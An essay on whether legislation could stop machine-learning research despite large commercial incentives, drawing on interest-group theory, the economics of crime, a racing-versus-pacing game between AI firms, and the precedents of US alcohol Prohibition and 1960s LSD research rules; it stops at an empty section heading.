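# Whether law can stop machine-learning research when the commercial rewards are large

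## What it would mean to stop machine-learning research by law

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs acquire their abilities from data, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It underlies chatbots, image generators, translation software and most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI). Machine-learning research is the work of making such systems more capable. It ranges from ideas that one person can test on a laptop to training runs that occupy whole data centres for months.

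Companies, investors and governments expect great wealth and power from machine-learning research. Some researchers and politicians fear what it could lead to, above all superintelligence, or AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. In 2026, legislators proposed bills against it. A common objection is that no such law could work, because the people who expect to profit would block, weaken or break it, or move abroad. Whether this is right depends on which part of the research a law targets and what counts as stopping it.

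### The parts of the research

A machine-learning model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train it, developers repeatedly run it on examples, measure its errors and have the computer change the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. Much of the research involves finding better ways to do this, such as changing the model's structure, improving the rule for adjusting the parameters or choosing better examples.

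Such a recipe may fit into a few pages and a few hundred lines of code, which makes it hard for legislators to control. Once someone has published it, anyone can copy it. In the United States, a law against publishing it would also be a prior restraint, a legal bar on expression before publication, which courts rarely allow. Open-weight models are similarly hard to control because their developers have put the trained parameters online, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

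Data is almost as hard to take back, since much of it is text and images that many parties have already collected from the internet. Researchers are easier to find because they have employers and salaries. A government could forbid a company to employ them on certain work, though it could not easily keep them from taking a job in another country. Capital is even more visible, because the sums are so large that they come mostly from big companies and professional investors, who keep accounts and answer to regulators.

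Chips and data centres are what a government can most easily count, inspect or switch off. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with advanced AI, reports the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that progress in computing hardware depends on a few expensive chip factories, which regulators could easily target and nobody could build in secret. It also describes Anthony Berglas's more drastic proposal to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones. Berglas later dropped the idea because he concluded that nobody could effectively restrict hardware.

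Hardware matters so much because a large training run needs a great deal of it. Engineers measure a run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations. One chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 of 2022, would need about 3,200 years for a run of 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips would need 116 days if they never stood idle, but in practice they often do. A developer who wants the result within months therefore needs tens of thousands of chips, a building to hold them and enough electricity for a town. But a test run of 10^20 operations, enough to try many new ideas on a small model, takes one such chip about 28 hours.

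Banning frontier training and banning algorithmic research would take very different laws. Only a few firms train the most capable models, and they spend billions of dollars doing it. Thousands of people in universities, small companies and private homes can do algorithmic research, the search for better methods. To end frontier training, a government would have to monitor some very large data centers, whereas ending algorithmic research would mean monitoring what people do on ordinary computers.

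Algorithmic research and compute are connected, however. Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If they halved it every year, then after five years a developer could do with 10^26 operations what once took 3.2 × 10^27, so a fixed limit on frontier training would allow more capable models each year. The leading firms also run many of their algorithmic experiments on a scale that no private person could afford, and a limit on chips would slow those experiments too.

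### Four results and the ways to defeat a law

A restriction on research can have at least four results, and "it cannot be stopped" is a different claim for each of them.

- A full stop: the research ends. The sceptic's claim is easiest to defend here, because a single group that carries on anywhere is enough to make it true.
- A cap: the research continues below a set level, such as a limit on training compute. To show that a cap is impossible, the sceptic must show that developers would go over the level without detection, or that no government would hold them to it.
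- A delay: the research comes later than it would have. A moratorium, a halt meant to last until a date or a condition is met, aims at this. The sceptic must now say that the law would cost developers hardly any time at all, which is a much bolder claim.
- Relocation: the research continues in another country. The law has then worked inside its own borders, and what matters is how much of the work moved and how well it went in the new place.

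People who want a moratorium until safety methods improve need only a delay, while people who believe that one superintelligent system anywhere would be fatal need a nearly complete stop, at least to the research that leads to such a system. An example showing that law cannot stop research almost completely may not show that it cannot delay it.

Opponents with money can defeat a restriction at home by keeping it from passing (blocking), having it weakened or repealed later (erosion), or breaking it in secret (evasion). Any restriction on a profitable technology should be tested against these three and against relocation. Blocking is the hardest to study because it leaves no law behind. A list of enacted bans omits every ban that lobbyists killed in committee, so counting successes from it makes bans seem easier to pass than they are.

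### The dispute from 2000 to 2022

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, started the modern dispute with an essay in Wired (2000). Joy feared genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (the building of machines on the scale of molecules) because their products might copy themselves out of control. Joy thought the only realistic answer was relinquishment, which meant restricting the development of the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

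Joy recognized the problem of incentives. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had come largely from government laboratories, whereas corporations were developing the new technologies under competitive pressure and for potentially enormous profits. Ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining, and anyone can copy them. Inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work inside companies that guard their secrets. Joy took hope from the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally, and from the treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical arms. But those weapons had no civilian market, and by Joy's own account the United States gave up biological ones because it judged that it would be safer without them. The precedent shows that states can renounce a weapon, but it is weak evidence that they would renounce a product companies are eager to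 sell.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil replied within the year in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), agreeing that the dangers were real but rejecting the remedy. Kurzweil argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology like a single project, because it followed from a trend towards smaller parts in every branch of engineering. Kurzweil also argued that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for companies and nations, and that a broad ban would drive the work underground, to the least responsible people. Kurzweil did accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, mainly citing a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not build machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment. This example suits Kurzweil's case because developers would give up one dangerous feature and could still profit from the rest of the field. Fine-grained relinquishment is plausible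 where the dangerous feature can be separated like this, but in machine learning the same general improvement that makes a model dangerous may be what customers pay for.

Ralph Merkle, another nanotechnologist, took a harder position in an interview preserved in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*. Relinquishment, he said, "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all". If 99.99 per cent of developers comply, the remaining 0.01 per cent become the only ones developing the technology. This standard makes sense for a self-copying machine that one careless laboratory could release. It fits frontier training much less well, since a group with one ten-thousandth of the chips needs ten thousand times as long for the same run.

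Unlike some others who answered Joy, Brown and Duguid (2001) did not think the technology inevitable. In *Don't Count Society Out*, they complained that technological prophecy suffers from tunnel vision, which makes the future look unavoidable because it leaves out the society around the machines.

According to Sotala and Yampolskiy's summary, James Hughes, of Trinity College in Connecticut, argued in a 2001 essay that attempts to outlaw a technology only make it move to other countries. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007), Hughes added that moratoria "cannot and will not be implemented". He reasoned that the same knowledge yields both weapons and medicines, and that governments had never been willing to lose the medicines. He also argued that governments needed dangerous research for defence, for instance to make vaccines against germs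 that an enemy might release.

Hughes wanted international agencies instead, with powers of surveillance and inspection backed in the last resort by military force. It is hard to see why governments that would never accept a moratorium would accept such agencies, and an agency with those powers could enforce a cap as well as a safety rule. Hughes also believed that the idea of a "facility" was "completely irrelevant" in AI research, so inspectors would have no sites to inspect. This belief was reasonable in 2007 and remains roughly true of algorithmic research, but firms now train frontier models in some of the largest industrial facilities in the world.

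Goertzel and Pitt (2012), who were building an AI system themselves, made the fullest early case against an AI ban in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. Their subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. They considered a ban before and after an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that would convince the public and politicians that AGI was near. Before that moment, they argued, a ban would have to cover useful everyday software, because nobody could distinguish ordinary AI from work that leads to AGI. A workshop of a dozen specialists had recently tried to devise tests for progress towards AGI and had reached no definite conclusion. Goertzel and Pitt asked who would stop a hedge fund programmer from replacing an approved statistical formula with a learning algorithm. After the Sputnik moment, they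 argued, everyone would see the value of AGI, and development would move faster than diplomacy.

They found hardly any advanced economy that had slowed a technology that was vaguely defined, had obvious economic benefits in the short to medium term, was useful in many industries, and posed long-term, speculative risks. Nuclear power was a partial exception, which they attributed to its clear definition, its modest benefits confined to one sector, and its immediate risks.

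The list is a useful guide to what to look for in other cases, but two parts of the argument are weaker than they look. First, a law could limit training compute by counting operations, without defining AGI, although it would miss dangerous systems that need little compute. Second, Goertzel and Pitt conceded that a widely violated international ban would slow development "somewhat" while moving it to less scrupulous states. They regarded that as a failure, and for their purposes it may have been one, but such a ban would still delay development as well as relocate it.

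In a survey that first appeared online in December 2014, Sotala and Yampolskiy found no historical precedent for a "general, multi-use technology" like AGI "being successfully relinquished for good", and they did not consider relinquishment viable. Sceptics still make versions of this argument. The environmental writer Bill McKibben had offered several precedents, among them that Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s, that China gave up seafaring in the 1400s, and that modern societies had decided against the pesticide DDT, CFC refrigerants and genetically modified crops. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that Japan later fought in the Second World War and China now has a navy, that DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, and that American farmers grow modified crops widely.

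If a technology must be stopped "for good", restraint fails when a country gives the technology up for generations and then resumes it, or when a neighbouring country keeps it. The verdict is strong against a full stop, but the same two authors cautiously favoured regulation. They reasoned that governments had brought many technologies under international rules and that an arms race in AGI would be among the worst possible outcomes.

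Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought". Grace criticised a habit of treating any force above zero as unlimited, so that a pause that cannot last forever counts as no pause, and any commercial incentive counts as irresistible. Grace listed technologies whose progress or use seemed far slower than it could have been because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning, geoengineering and vaccines against strep A. Strep A is a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, yet American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against it from the 1970s to the 2000s. Valuable technologies can also be delayed for a long time without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to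 turn it into a drug until 1939.

The list is a set of quick guesses, as Grace more or less admits, and it mixes laws with research ethics and stigma. Matthijs Maas and AI Impacts have collected cases more systematically. The list does not show how much money anyone lost, which the sceptic would want to know. It does not contradict the 2014 verdict, because many valuable technologies can have come late even though no general-purpose one has disappeared for good. Grace also argued that if a kind of AI would ruin its own makers, they have no commercial reason to build it. But they act on the benefit they expect, and they may be mistaken about it.

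### The argument from incentives

With the dates and personalities removed, the sceptical case comes to this:

1. The people who carry out and finance machine-learning research expect very large benefits from it. An expected benefit is the size of a possible gain multiplied by its probability, so a 1 per cent chance of a trillion dollars is worth ten billion, and it can attract investment before any profit exists.
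2. They expect to keep much of the gain as revenue or power. In other words, the capturable value is high.
3. Each of them has enough at stake to fight for the research, while the harms and risks fall thinly on a public that has little reason to organise.
4. They will therefore block a restrictive law or, if it passes, erode it.
5. If the law survives, they or others will evade it, because inspectors cannot detect much of the research.
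6. If one country enforces the law well, the research will relocate to another, which will welcome the wealth and the military advantage.
7. So no law can stop machine-learning research.

Premises 4 to 6 have to mean that the opponents will succeed, since there is little doubt that they will try. Partial success is enough if "stop" in the conclusion means a full stop, but if it means a delay, they must succeed almost completely, and soon. Premise 5 is far more convincing for algorithmic research than for frontier training, and premise 6 holds for frontier training only if the second country can get the chips. Premise 3 leaves out the financial interests in favor of a slowdown. Sotala and Yampolskiy observed that some established interests would gain from slowing AGI down.

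Only some earlier restrictions are fair tests of these premises. A ban that held even though an industry stood to lose a great deal from it is strong evidence against premise 4, but a ban on something nobody could have sold is almost no evidence, however long it lasted.

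## How concentrated expected gains work against a ban

The sceptic's third premise is that a few people have enough at stake to fight for the research, and the fourth is that they will win. Both draw on a theory of interest groups that economists and political scientists developed between the 1960s and the 1980s. Its standard examples are tariffs, oil quotas and truck regulations. The fifth premise, evasion, draws on a separate theory from the economics of crime.

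### Why a few firms can out-organise the public

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that a group with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if every member is rational and all of them agree on what they want. A tariff or a repealed law benefits everyone in the group, including those who did nothing to get it. Each member therefore compares the time and money that helping would take with the difference their help would make, which is tiny in a large group. Most members leave the work to others, which economists call free riding.

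Olson gave three reasons why size weakens a group. Each member receives a smaller share of the gain, one member or a handful are less likely to gain enough to justify paying for the effort themselves, and organising takes more work because there are more people to find and bargain with. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough to justify paying the whole cost alone. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices whether a given member contributes. It acts only if someone compels its members or offers them something they can get only by joining. American doctors, for example, joined their medical association partly for its journals and its help with malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product of providing such services.

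An example with invented numbers shows how lopsided the incentives can be. A proposed ban would cost five AI firms $10 billion each, or $50 billion in all. Without the ban, 250 million adults would lose $400 each, or $100 billion in all. A $100 million campaign would raise or lower the chance of the ban by ten percentage points, and smaller sums would have proportionally smaller effects.

| Who pays | Stake | Payment | Change in the chance of a ban | Expected return |
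|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | $10 billion | $100 million | 10 percentage points | $1 billion |
| One citizen | $400 | $20 | 0.000002 percentage points | less than a thousandth of a cent |
| All citizens together | $100 billion | $100 million (40 cents each) | 10 percentage points | $10 billion |

A single firm would pay for the whole campaign and expect to get back ten times what it spent. The public would get back a hundred times what it spent, but no individual citizen has a selfish reason to contribute $20.

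Self-interested citizens can have little reason to campaign for a ban even when the harm to each of them is large. If citizens feared for their lives and each valued the ban at $100,000, a $20 donation would still bring the donor an expected benefit of only a fifth of a cent. The sceptic's third premise, that the harms fall "thinly" on the public, is therefore slightly off. Self-interested citizens stay inactive mainly because none of them has much influence, and a greater danger does not change that.

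People do give money to causes, but Olson set aside philanthropic and religious organisations because he did not think his theory particularly useful for studying them. A donor who cares about all 250 million people also counts their losses, which makes a $20 donation worth $2,000 on the numbers above. One rich donor who thinks this way can pay for the entire campaign, which turns the latent group into a privileged one. Opposition to AI research comes partly from people with such motives, so the theory probably underestimates it.

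Olson's evidence came from American lobbying. An official index from the late 1940s listed 1,247 lobbying organisations, not counting Indian tribes, and 825 of them represented business. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. But Olson thought business as a whole was a latent group like any other. The National Association of Manufacturers spent up to $5.5 million a year on politics but could not stop measures it opposed. An industry is strongest on issues that matter mainly to that industry. By this reasoning, the few developers of frontier models can easily organise against a cap on training compute, while the many companies that use AI are nearly as hard to organise as consumers.

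### What industries get from government

Lobbying still works only if politicians go along with it. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) explained why they do. Citizens vote infrequently and on many issues at once, so they rarely have reason to study one measure that costs them a little. An industry that cares about the measure can offer a party votes, money and staff. ProMarket (2021), an online magazine, traces to Olson the part of the argument that producers, as the more compact group, solve their organising problem and win.

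Stigler's best example is the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. He estimated that the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. It preferred the quota because refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer. A politician who refuses such favours to ten large industries will face ten well-financed campaigns at the next election. The people who object to oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary shipyards are not organised into a party that could back that politician.

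Stigler wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". An essay in ProMarket fifty years later cites this line as its first example of his overclaiming, and Stigler himself allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. His theory is still useful for predicting that AI firms would try to turn regulation into a barrier against newcomers if they could not block it altogether. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman observed that even rules that improve safety can have this effect. Large drug companies can afford the trials that American regulators require far more easily than small ones can, and many small banks closed because of the costs of the 2010 financial reforms. A licence for frontier training would suit a leading AI firm much better than a ban, since a ban would leave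 no market to protect. Exemptions for approved companies might therefore gradually weaken a ban.

Concentrated interests can also work in favour of a restriction. In the 1920s trucks began to take freight from American railways, and the railways used state regulation against them. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler found that states set stricter limits where railway journeys were short, because trucks competed best over short distances, and looser limits where farmers owned many trucks. Together with road quality, these factors explained about half the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Professions and industries that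 expect to lose business to AI could likewise help to obtain limits on it, if they organise.

### Four kinds of politics

In the 1980 collection *The Politics of Regulation*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson rejected as much too simple the theory that industries capture their regulators, according to *Models of Regulation*, DeLong's 1982 review of the book. Wilson distinguished four kinds of politics by whether a policy's costs and benefits are concentrated or diffuse. The examples below come from *The Study of American Government* (2017), a textbook that uses the same scheme.

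| | Concentrated costs | Diffuse costs |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated benefits | Interest-group politics: unions and employers fight over compulsory notice of plant closures | Client politics: farmers receive price supports, and consumers hardly notice the cost |
| Diffuse benefits | Entrepreneurial politics: the public gets cleaner air, and carmakers pay at first | Majoritarian politics: nearly everyone pays for Social Security and nearly everyone receives it |

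Supporters of a ban on frontier training see it as an entrepreneurial policy, one that would make the public safer while a few firms bore most of the cost. *The Study of American Government* calls it "remarkable" that such policies ever pass, because American government gives a determined minority so many chances to block them. They pass when someone dramatises the issue on behalf of unorganised people, as Ralph Nader did for consumers, or when an accident dramatises it. After chemicals from the Love Canal dump near Buffalo leaked into people's gardens, Congress created the Superfund programme in 1980 and taxed oil and chemical companies to pay for it. A dozen years later, only a few of the 1,300 sites first chosen for cleaning had been cleaned up.

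The scheme depends on the costs and benefits that people perceive, so an issue can move from one cell to another. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may see a ban as a personal loss, and if enough people do, the costs are diffuse too. An industry can also lose sympathy. American tobacco growers once received support as deserving farmers, but votes for their subsidies became harder to find once people worried about smoking.

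The legal scholar Peter Schuck, whom DeLong mentions in a note, raised the harder problem that often nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. This is true of much AI research, where the same person may hope for a new medicine and fear for their job without knowing which will come. People who have little sense of where their material interest lies are more open to persuasion. The firms, by contrast, can estimate what they will earn, even if the estimate turns out to be wrong.

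### When breaking the law pays

A ban that survives all this still has to be obeyed. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. People commit an offence if they expect more from it than from any lawful use of their time and money. If *Y* is the income from the offence, *f* the punishment, *p* the probability of conviction and *U* the value a person places on an outcome, the expected value of the offence is

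*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*).

For a firm that cares only about average returns and has no better use for its resources, committing the offence is worthwhile if the expected gain is greater than the probability of conviction times the penalty.

In an example with invented figures, a forbidden training run offers a firm a 10 per cent chance of $50 billion, so its expected gain is $5 billion before the cost of the run. The penalty is a fine of $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. Even if the firm is certain to pay the fine, the expected gain is almost fourteen times as large. To deter the firm, the fine would have to exceed $13.7 million a day if conviction is certain, and $137 million a day if the probability of conviction is 10 per cent.

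If the penalty is the loss of the whole company, including anything it gained from the run, deterrence depends on how much the company is worth. A firm worth $500 billion would obey the law if the probability of conviction were above about 1 per cent. A start-up worth $100 million has so little to lose that it would go ahead unless the probability were above 98 per cent. Becker recognised that fines alone cannot deter people who lack the resources to pay for the harm they do. However, a start-up of that size could not finance a frontier run without a richer backer or a supplier of chips. A law that also punished these partners would reach someone with more to lose, except in the case of algorithmic research, which a start-up can do on a few computers without a partner.

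Prison changes the calculation because shareholders pay a company's fine, but an executive serves a prison sentence in person. Becker counted the cost of prison as lost earnings plus the value the prisoner places on freedom, so it is usually higher for people who earn more. Suppose an executive who owns 1 per cent of the firm expects $50 million from the forbidden run and would give up $200 million to avoid five years in prison. A probability of conviction above 25 per cent would deter the executive. A founder who owns 20 per cent expects $1 billion, so if the founder would also give up $200 million to avoid prison, even certain conviction would not deter them. But the founder needs many engineers for a large run, and any of them could go to the police. An engineer who would receive a $1 million bonus and would give up $20 million to avoid prison refuses once the probability of conviction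 passes 5 per cent.

Becker also noted that well-paid offenders have more reason to spend money on lawyers, appeals and even bribes when they face prison, which lowers their probability of conviction. Whether a legislature should respond with longer sentences or more inspectors depends on the offenders' attitude to risk. People who enjoy risk respond more to a higher probability of conviction than to an equal percentage increase in the punishment, while people who dislike risk respond more to the punishment. The studies of American felonies that Becker cited suggested that offenders enjoy risk. No one has shown that this is true of AI executives, but there is another reason to favor inspectors. A developer who believes that a superintelligent system would put its owner beyond the reach of any court will ignore any penalty that comes after success, and will be deterred only by the chance of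 being stopped before the training run is finished.

### Gains that do not exist yet

The gains in all these sums are expected ones, and AI companies already raise money on expected gains. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. Yet in March 2025 it announced a financing round of up to $40 billion that valued the company at $300 billion, about eighty times that revenue. A few weeks later Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with no product to sell, reached a reported value of $32 billion. The investors were paying for the prospect of future income, which a ban on frontier training would take away.

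But an incentive that rests on expectations can also disappear quickly, and this is the best reply to the sceptic's point about evasion. Suppose the run in the example costs $4 billion and has an expected gain of $5 billion, which makes it worth financing. If investors come to believe that there is a 20 per cent chance of an effective ban before the money comes in, the expected gain falls to $4 billion. If they think the chance is any higher, they do better to invest elsewhere, and the run is prevented without any arrests.

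Even a temporary ban can have this effect. If investors discount future income at 10 per cent a year, a three-year delay reduces the value of the $5 billion to about $3.8 billion, less than the cost of the run. A two-year delay reduces it to about $4.1 billion, so the run is still just worth starting.

The reply works mainly for developers who need outside capital and lawful customers. A very profitable company can pay for a training run from its other business, although its directors would have to do the same calculation, and a government that wants a military advantage may not care about sales at all. Investors also have to believe the ban will last. If they expect Congress to repeal it within a year, they may keep funding a laboratory until then. A ban that seems likely but is not yet in force may even speed up the research, because developers hurry to finish, and it gives them a strong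 reason to spend money on lobbying. The threat to funding is therefore strongest after the law has passed and the first attempts to weaken it have failed.

### Why a firm may want a law that binds its rivals

So far the firms have all wanted the same thing, but they also compete, and each may dislike the race more than it dislikes regulation. In the table, which again uses invented values in billions of dollars, two firms decide whether to continue frontier training or stop. If both continue, they both pay for the race and share the risk of a disaster that would ruin them.

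| | Firm B stops | Firm B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A stops** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
| **Firm A continues** | A gets 10, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Firm A earns more by continuing, whatever firm B does. If B stops, A gets 10 by continuing and 5 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 3 by continuing and 0 by stopping. B is in the same position, so both continue and get 3, though both would prefer to stop together and get 5. Now suppose a law imposes an expected penalty of 6 on any firm that continues. A would then get 4 by continuing alone and lose 3 by continuing alongside B, so it stops, and so does B. Each is 2 better off than before the law and so has a selfish reason to support it. But the expected penalty has to be above 5, so the fine of $0.365 billion a year from the earlier example would not stop either firm.

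A call for a common slowdown, such as the heads of several American AI firms made in September 2026, is therefore compatible with ordinary commercial interest. But A and B would oppose the law if they thought the disaster unlikely and valued the race at 7 each. And if a third firm, in a country without the law, could take the whole market, stopping would again be worth nothing to them.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a more realistic version in which two firms can change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, more slowly than the firms can. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. "Pacing" means, roughly, that the firms wait for safety to catch up and then advance no faster than it does, so it delays them but does not stop them completely.

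If the risk is low, the only stable outcome under the two simple strategies compared is for both firms to race. If the risk is high, the only stable outcome is for both to pace themselves. At intermediate risk, both outcomes are stable, and a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. A law might then need only to assure each firm that the other will slow down too. Faster progress in safety and more patient firms also favour pacing.

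Their formulas also show how much danger it takes before restraint is good business. Starting level with safety, two equal firms earn at least as much by pacing together as by racing together if

λ ≥ (1 − *g*) × (α − β).

λ is the yearly risk of disaster from racing, averaged in a particular way, and *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow when they advance together at top speed. With invented values of 20 per cent a year for profit growth and one half for *g*, the risk must be at least 10 per cent a year. A firm that estimates the risk at 2 per cent would do better if everyone raced, although 2 per cent a year might horrify the public. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that they would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to others.

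This gap between what the firms would accept and what the public would want gives a government its strongest reason to step in. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) proposes limits on the pace of development for this purpose. Going slowly preserves the option of stopping if people learn that the technology is too dangerous. That option benefits everybody a little, so by Olson's reasoning hardly anybody will lobby for it. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a planner who does not know how productive safety research will be and must do it with the same computers that make AI more capable. If the research achieves little, a month of delay adds little safety, and it becomes harder to persuade anyone to accept the delay.

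Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If a firm can hide a new system until release, it can build a lead before its rival can respond, and the longer it can hide the system, the more tempting it is to cheat. A law that made developers disclose what they have in the laboratory could therefore make it easier for them to slow down, even if it banned nothing.

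## Alcohol and psychedelic drugs: trade and research under prohibition

The most familiar argument against banning anything profitable is that a ban only drives it underground, and the usual example is alcohol in the United States. From January 1920 to December 1933 the Constitution forbade Americans to make, transport or sell alcoholic drinks, though not to drink them. Bootleggers earned so much, at so little risk of conviction, that for many the crime met Becker's condition for a worthwhile offence. But they were selling a product, and research may respond to a ban differently. LSD allows a comparison of trade and research, because dealers sold it and scientists studied it under the same laws.

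### How much Americans drank

Bootleggers did not report their sales, so economists have to infer alcohol consumption from its effects. Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime, such as arrests for drunkenness. They estimated how each statistic had changed with drinking when alcohol was legal, then worked backwards from its level during Prohibition to estimate consumption. For example, if a 10 per cent fall in drinking had normally gone with a 5 per cent fall in arrests, a 20 per cent fall in arrests would imply that people were drinking 40 per cent less.

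"Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition" (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimates that drinking fell at first to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then rose within several years to 60 or 70 per cent. It was almost the same just after repeal, and returned to its old level over the following decade. On these estimates, Prohibition came nowhere near ending drinking, but Americans still drank about a third less after years of bootlegging. It is less clear that the law was still responsible by then. If it was, one would expect drinking to have jumped at repeal in 1933, although repeal came during the Depression, when people had little to spend.

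The statistics also have faults. Cirrhosis of the liver takes years or decades to develop but can improve soon after a drinker stops, so deaths from it respond faster to a fall in drinking than to a rise. Police may arrest fewer drunks because they are busy with other work, and badly made liquor kills people who would have survived the same amount of legal whiskey.

One of the two economists later reached a conclusion much less favourable to Prohibition. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Miron (1999) found that it had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. The ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or prices may hardly have risen because bootleggers could cheaply avoid taxes and regulations. In *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, Dills and Miron (2003) found that state bans had a minimal effect on cirrhosis. Deaths from the disease had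 also begun to fall before 1920, so simply comparing deaths before and after national Prohibition overstates its effect. Dills and Miron still estimated that the national ban reduced cirrhosis by 10 to 20 per cent.

*Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the price of beer rose by more than 700 per cent and that of spirits by 270 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that prices hardly rose. Sellers moved from beer to spirits because their largest cost was avoiding detection, and whiskey takes up less room than beer. In machine learning, the corresponding move would be from large training runs to research that fits on a few computers.

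### Who wanted repeal

Brewers and distillers had more to lose from Prohibition than anyone else, but failed to block it. The Anti-Saloon League had organised Protestant churches against them and judged politicians on this one issue. The federal income tax, which began in 1913, also meant the government could afford to lose its taxes on alcohol, which until then had supplied roughly a third of federal revenue.

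The Depression strengthened the case for taxing legal alcohol. Income tax receipts fell by more than half between 1930 and 1933, while the government collected almost nothing from a large illegal trade. The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, which drew much of its money from rich industrialists such as Pierre du Pont, argued that taxes on legal drink would allow Congress to lower income taxes. Many voters had underestimated the cost of enforcement and had since seen the crime that came with Prohibition. Congress legalised and taxed weak beer in the spring of 1933, and by December enough states had ratified repeal.

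Prohibition therefore took thirteen years to erode, and much of the money used to oppose it came from people outside the drink trade. A ban on frontier training could attract similar opponents if a government short of revenue began to consider what AI companies would pay in tax.

### LSD research and the rules of 1962

LSD and psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, are psychedelics, drugs that strongly alter perception and mood. The Swiss company Sandoz first made LSD in 1938, and it reached the United States in 1949. Psychiatrists hoped it would aid psychotherapy, especially for neuroses and alcoholism. More than 40,000 people received it between 1950 and 1965, according to *Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency* (Petranker, Anderson and Farb, 2020). The National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), a federal agency, sponsored much of this early work.

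Until 1963 a drug company could send a new drug to almost any qualified doctor who agreed to investigate it. One company sent doctors thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in unborn children, and about 16,000 patients received it before the danger became clear. Congress responded with the Drug Amendments of 1962.

Oram (2016), in *Prohibited or regulated?*, a history based partly on Food and Drug Administration (FDA) files, describes the new rules. Before testing a drug on people, a sponsor had to send the FDA a research plan, the investigators' qualifications, and data on the drug's chemistry, manufacture and effects in animals. The tests could then begin at once, but the FDA could end them if it found the submission inadequate. Before selling the drug, a company also had to prove in controlled trials that the drug worked.

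The FDA let Sandoz continue with LSD, partly because over 1,000 papers had recorded no deaths or serious side effects. Sandoz chose to supply only hospital researchers with government backing, 17 at first and about 70 by 1966. Other researchers could apply to the FDA themselves, but only the manufacturer could produce much of the data they needed, and the FDA kept Sandoz's file confidential. Harold Abramson, a New York psychiatrist who had worked with LSD since 1951, asked Sandoz for the data, and the company refused. An FDA inspector told Abramson that nobody doubted his qualifications, but the agency terminated his application in July 1965. A California foundation that had given psychedelics to about 350 people lost its permission the same year, because it lacked the same data and several of its investigators had no medical training.

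By then many young Americans were taking LSD for pleasure. A federal law of 1965 banned its manufacture and sale outside legitimate commerce and research. In April 1966, two months after the law took effect, Sandoz stopped distributing LSD worldwide. It blamed the black market and the publicity, but its patent had also expired, and it had no plans to seek approval to sell the drug. Senator Robert F. Kennedy complained at a hearing that 70 research programmes had shrunk to nine, although the FDA considered all of them worthwhile. The agencies had saved what research they could by letting 12 investigators continue while those investigators wrote their own applications, and the NIMH took over the remaining LSD.

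The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 put LSD and psilocybin in Schedule I, the strictest class, for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use and no accepted safety under medical supervision. Researchers could still register to use them. Once health officials had recommended an applicant, the Attorney General could refuse only on narrow grounds, such as a drug-related felony. The NIMH stopped funding psychedelic research in 1974, and by 1976 no American programme remained.

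### What ended the research

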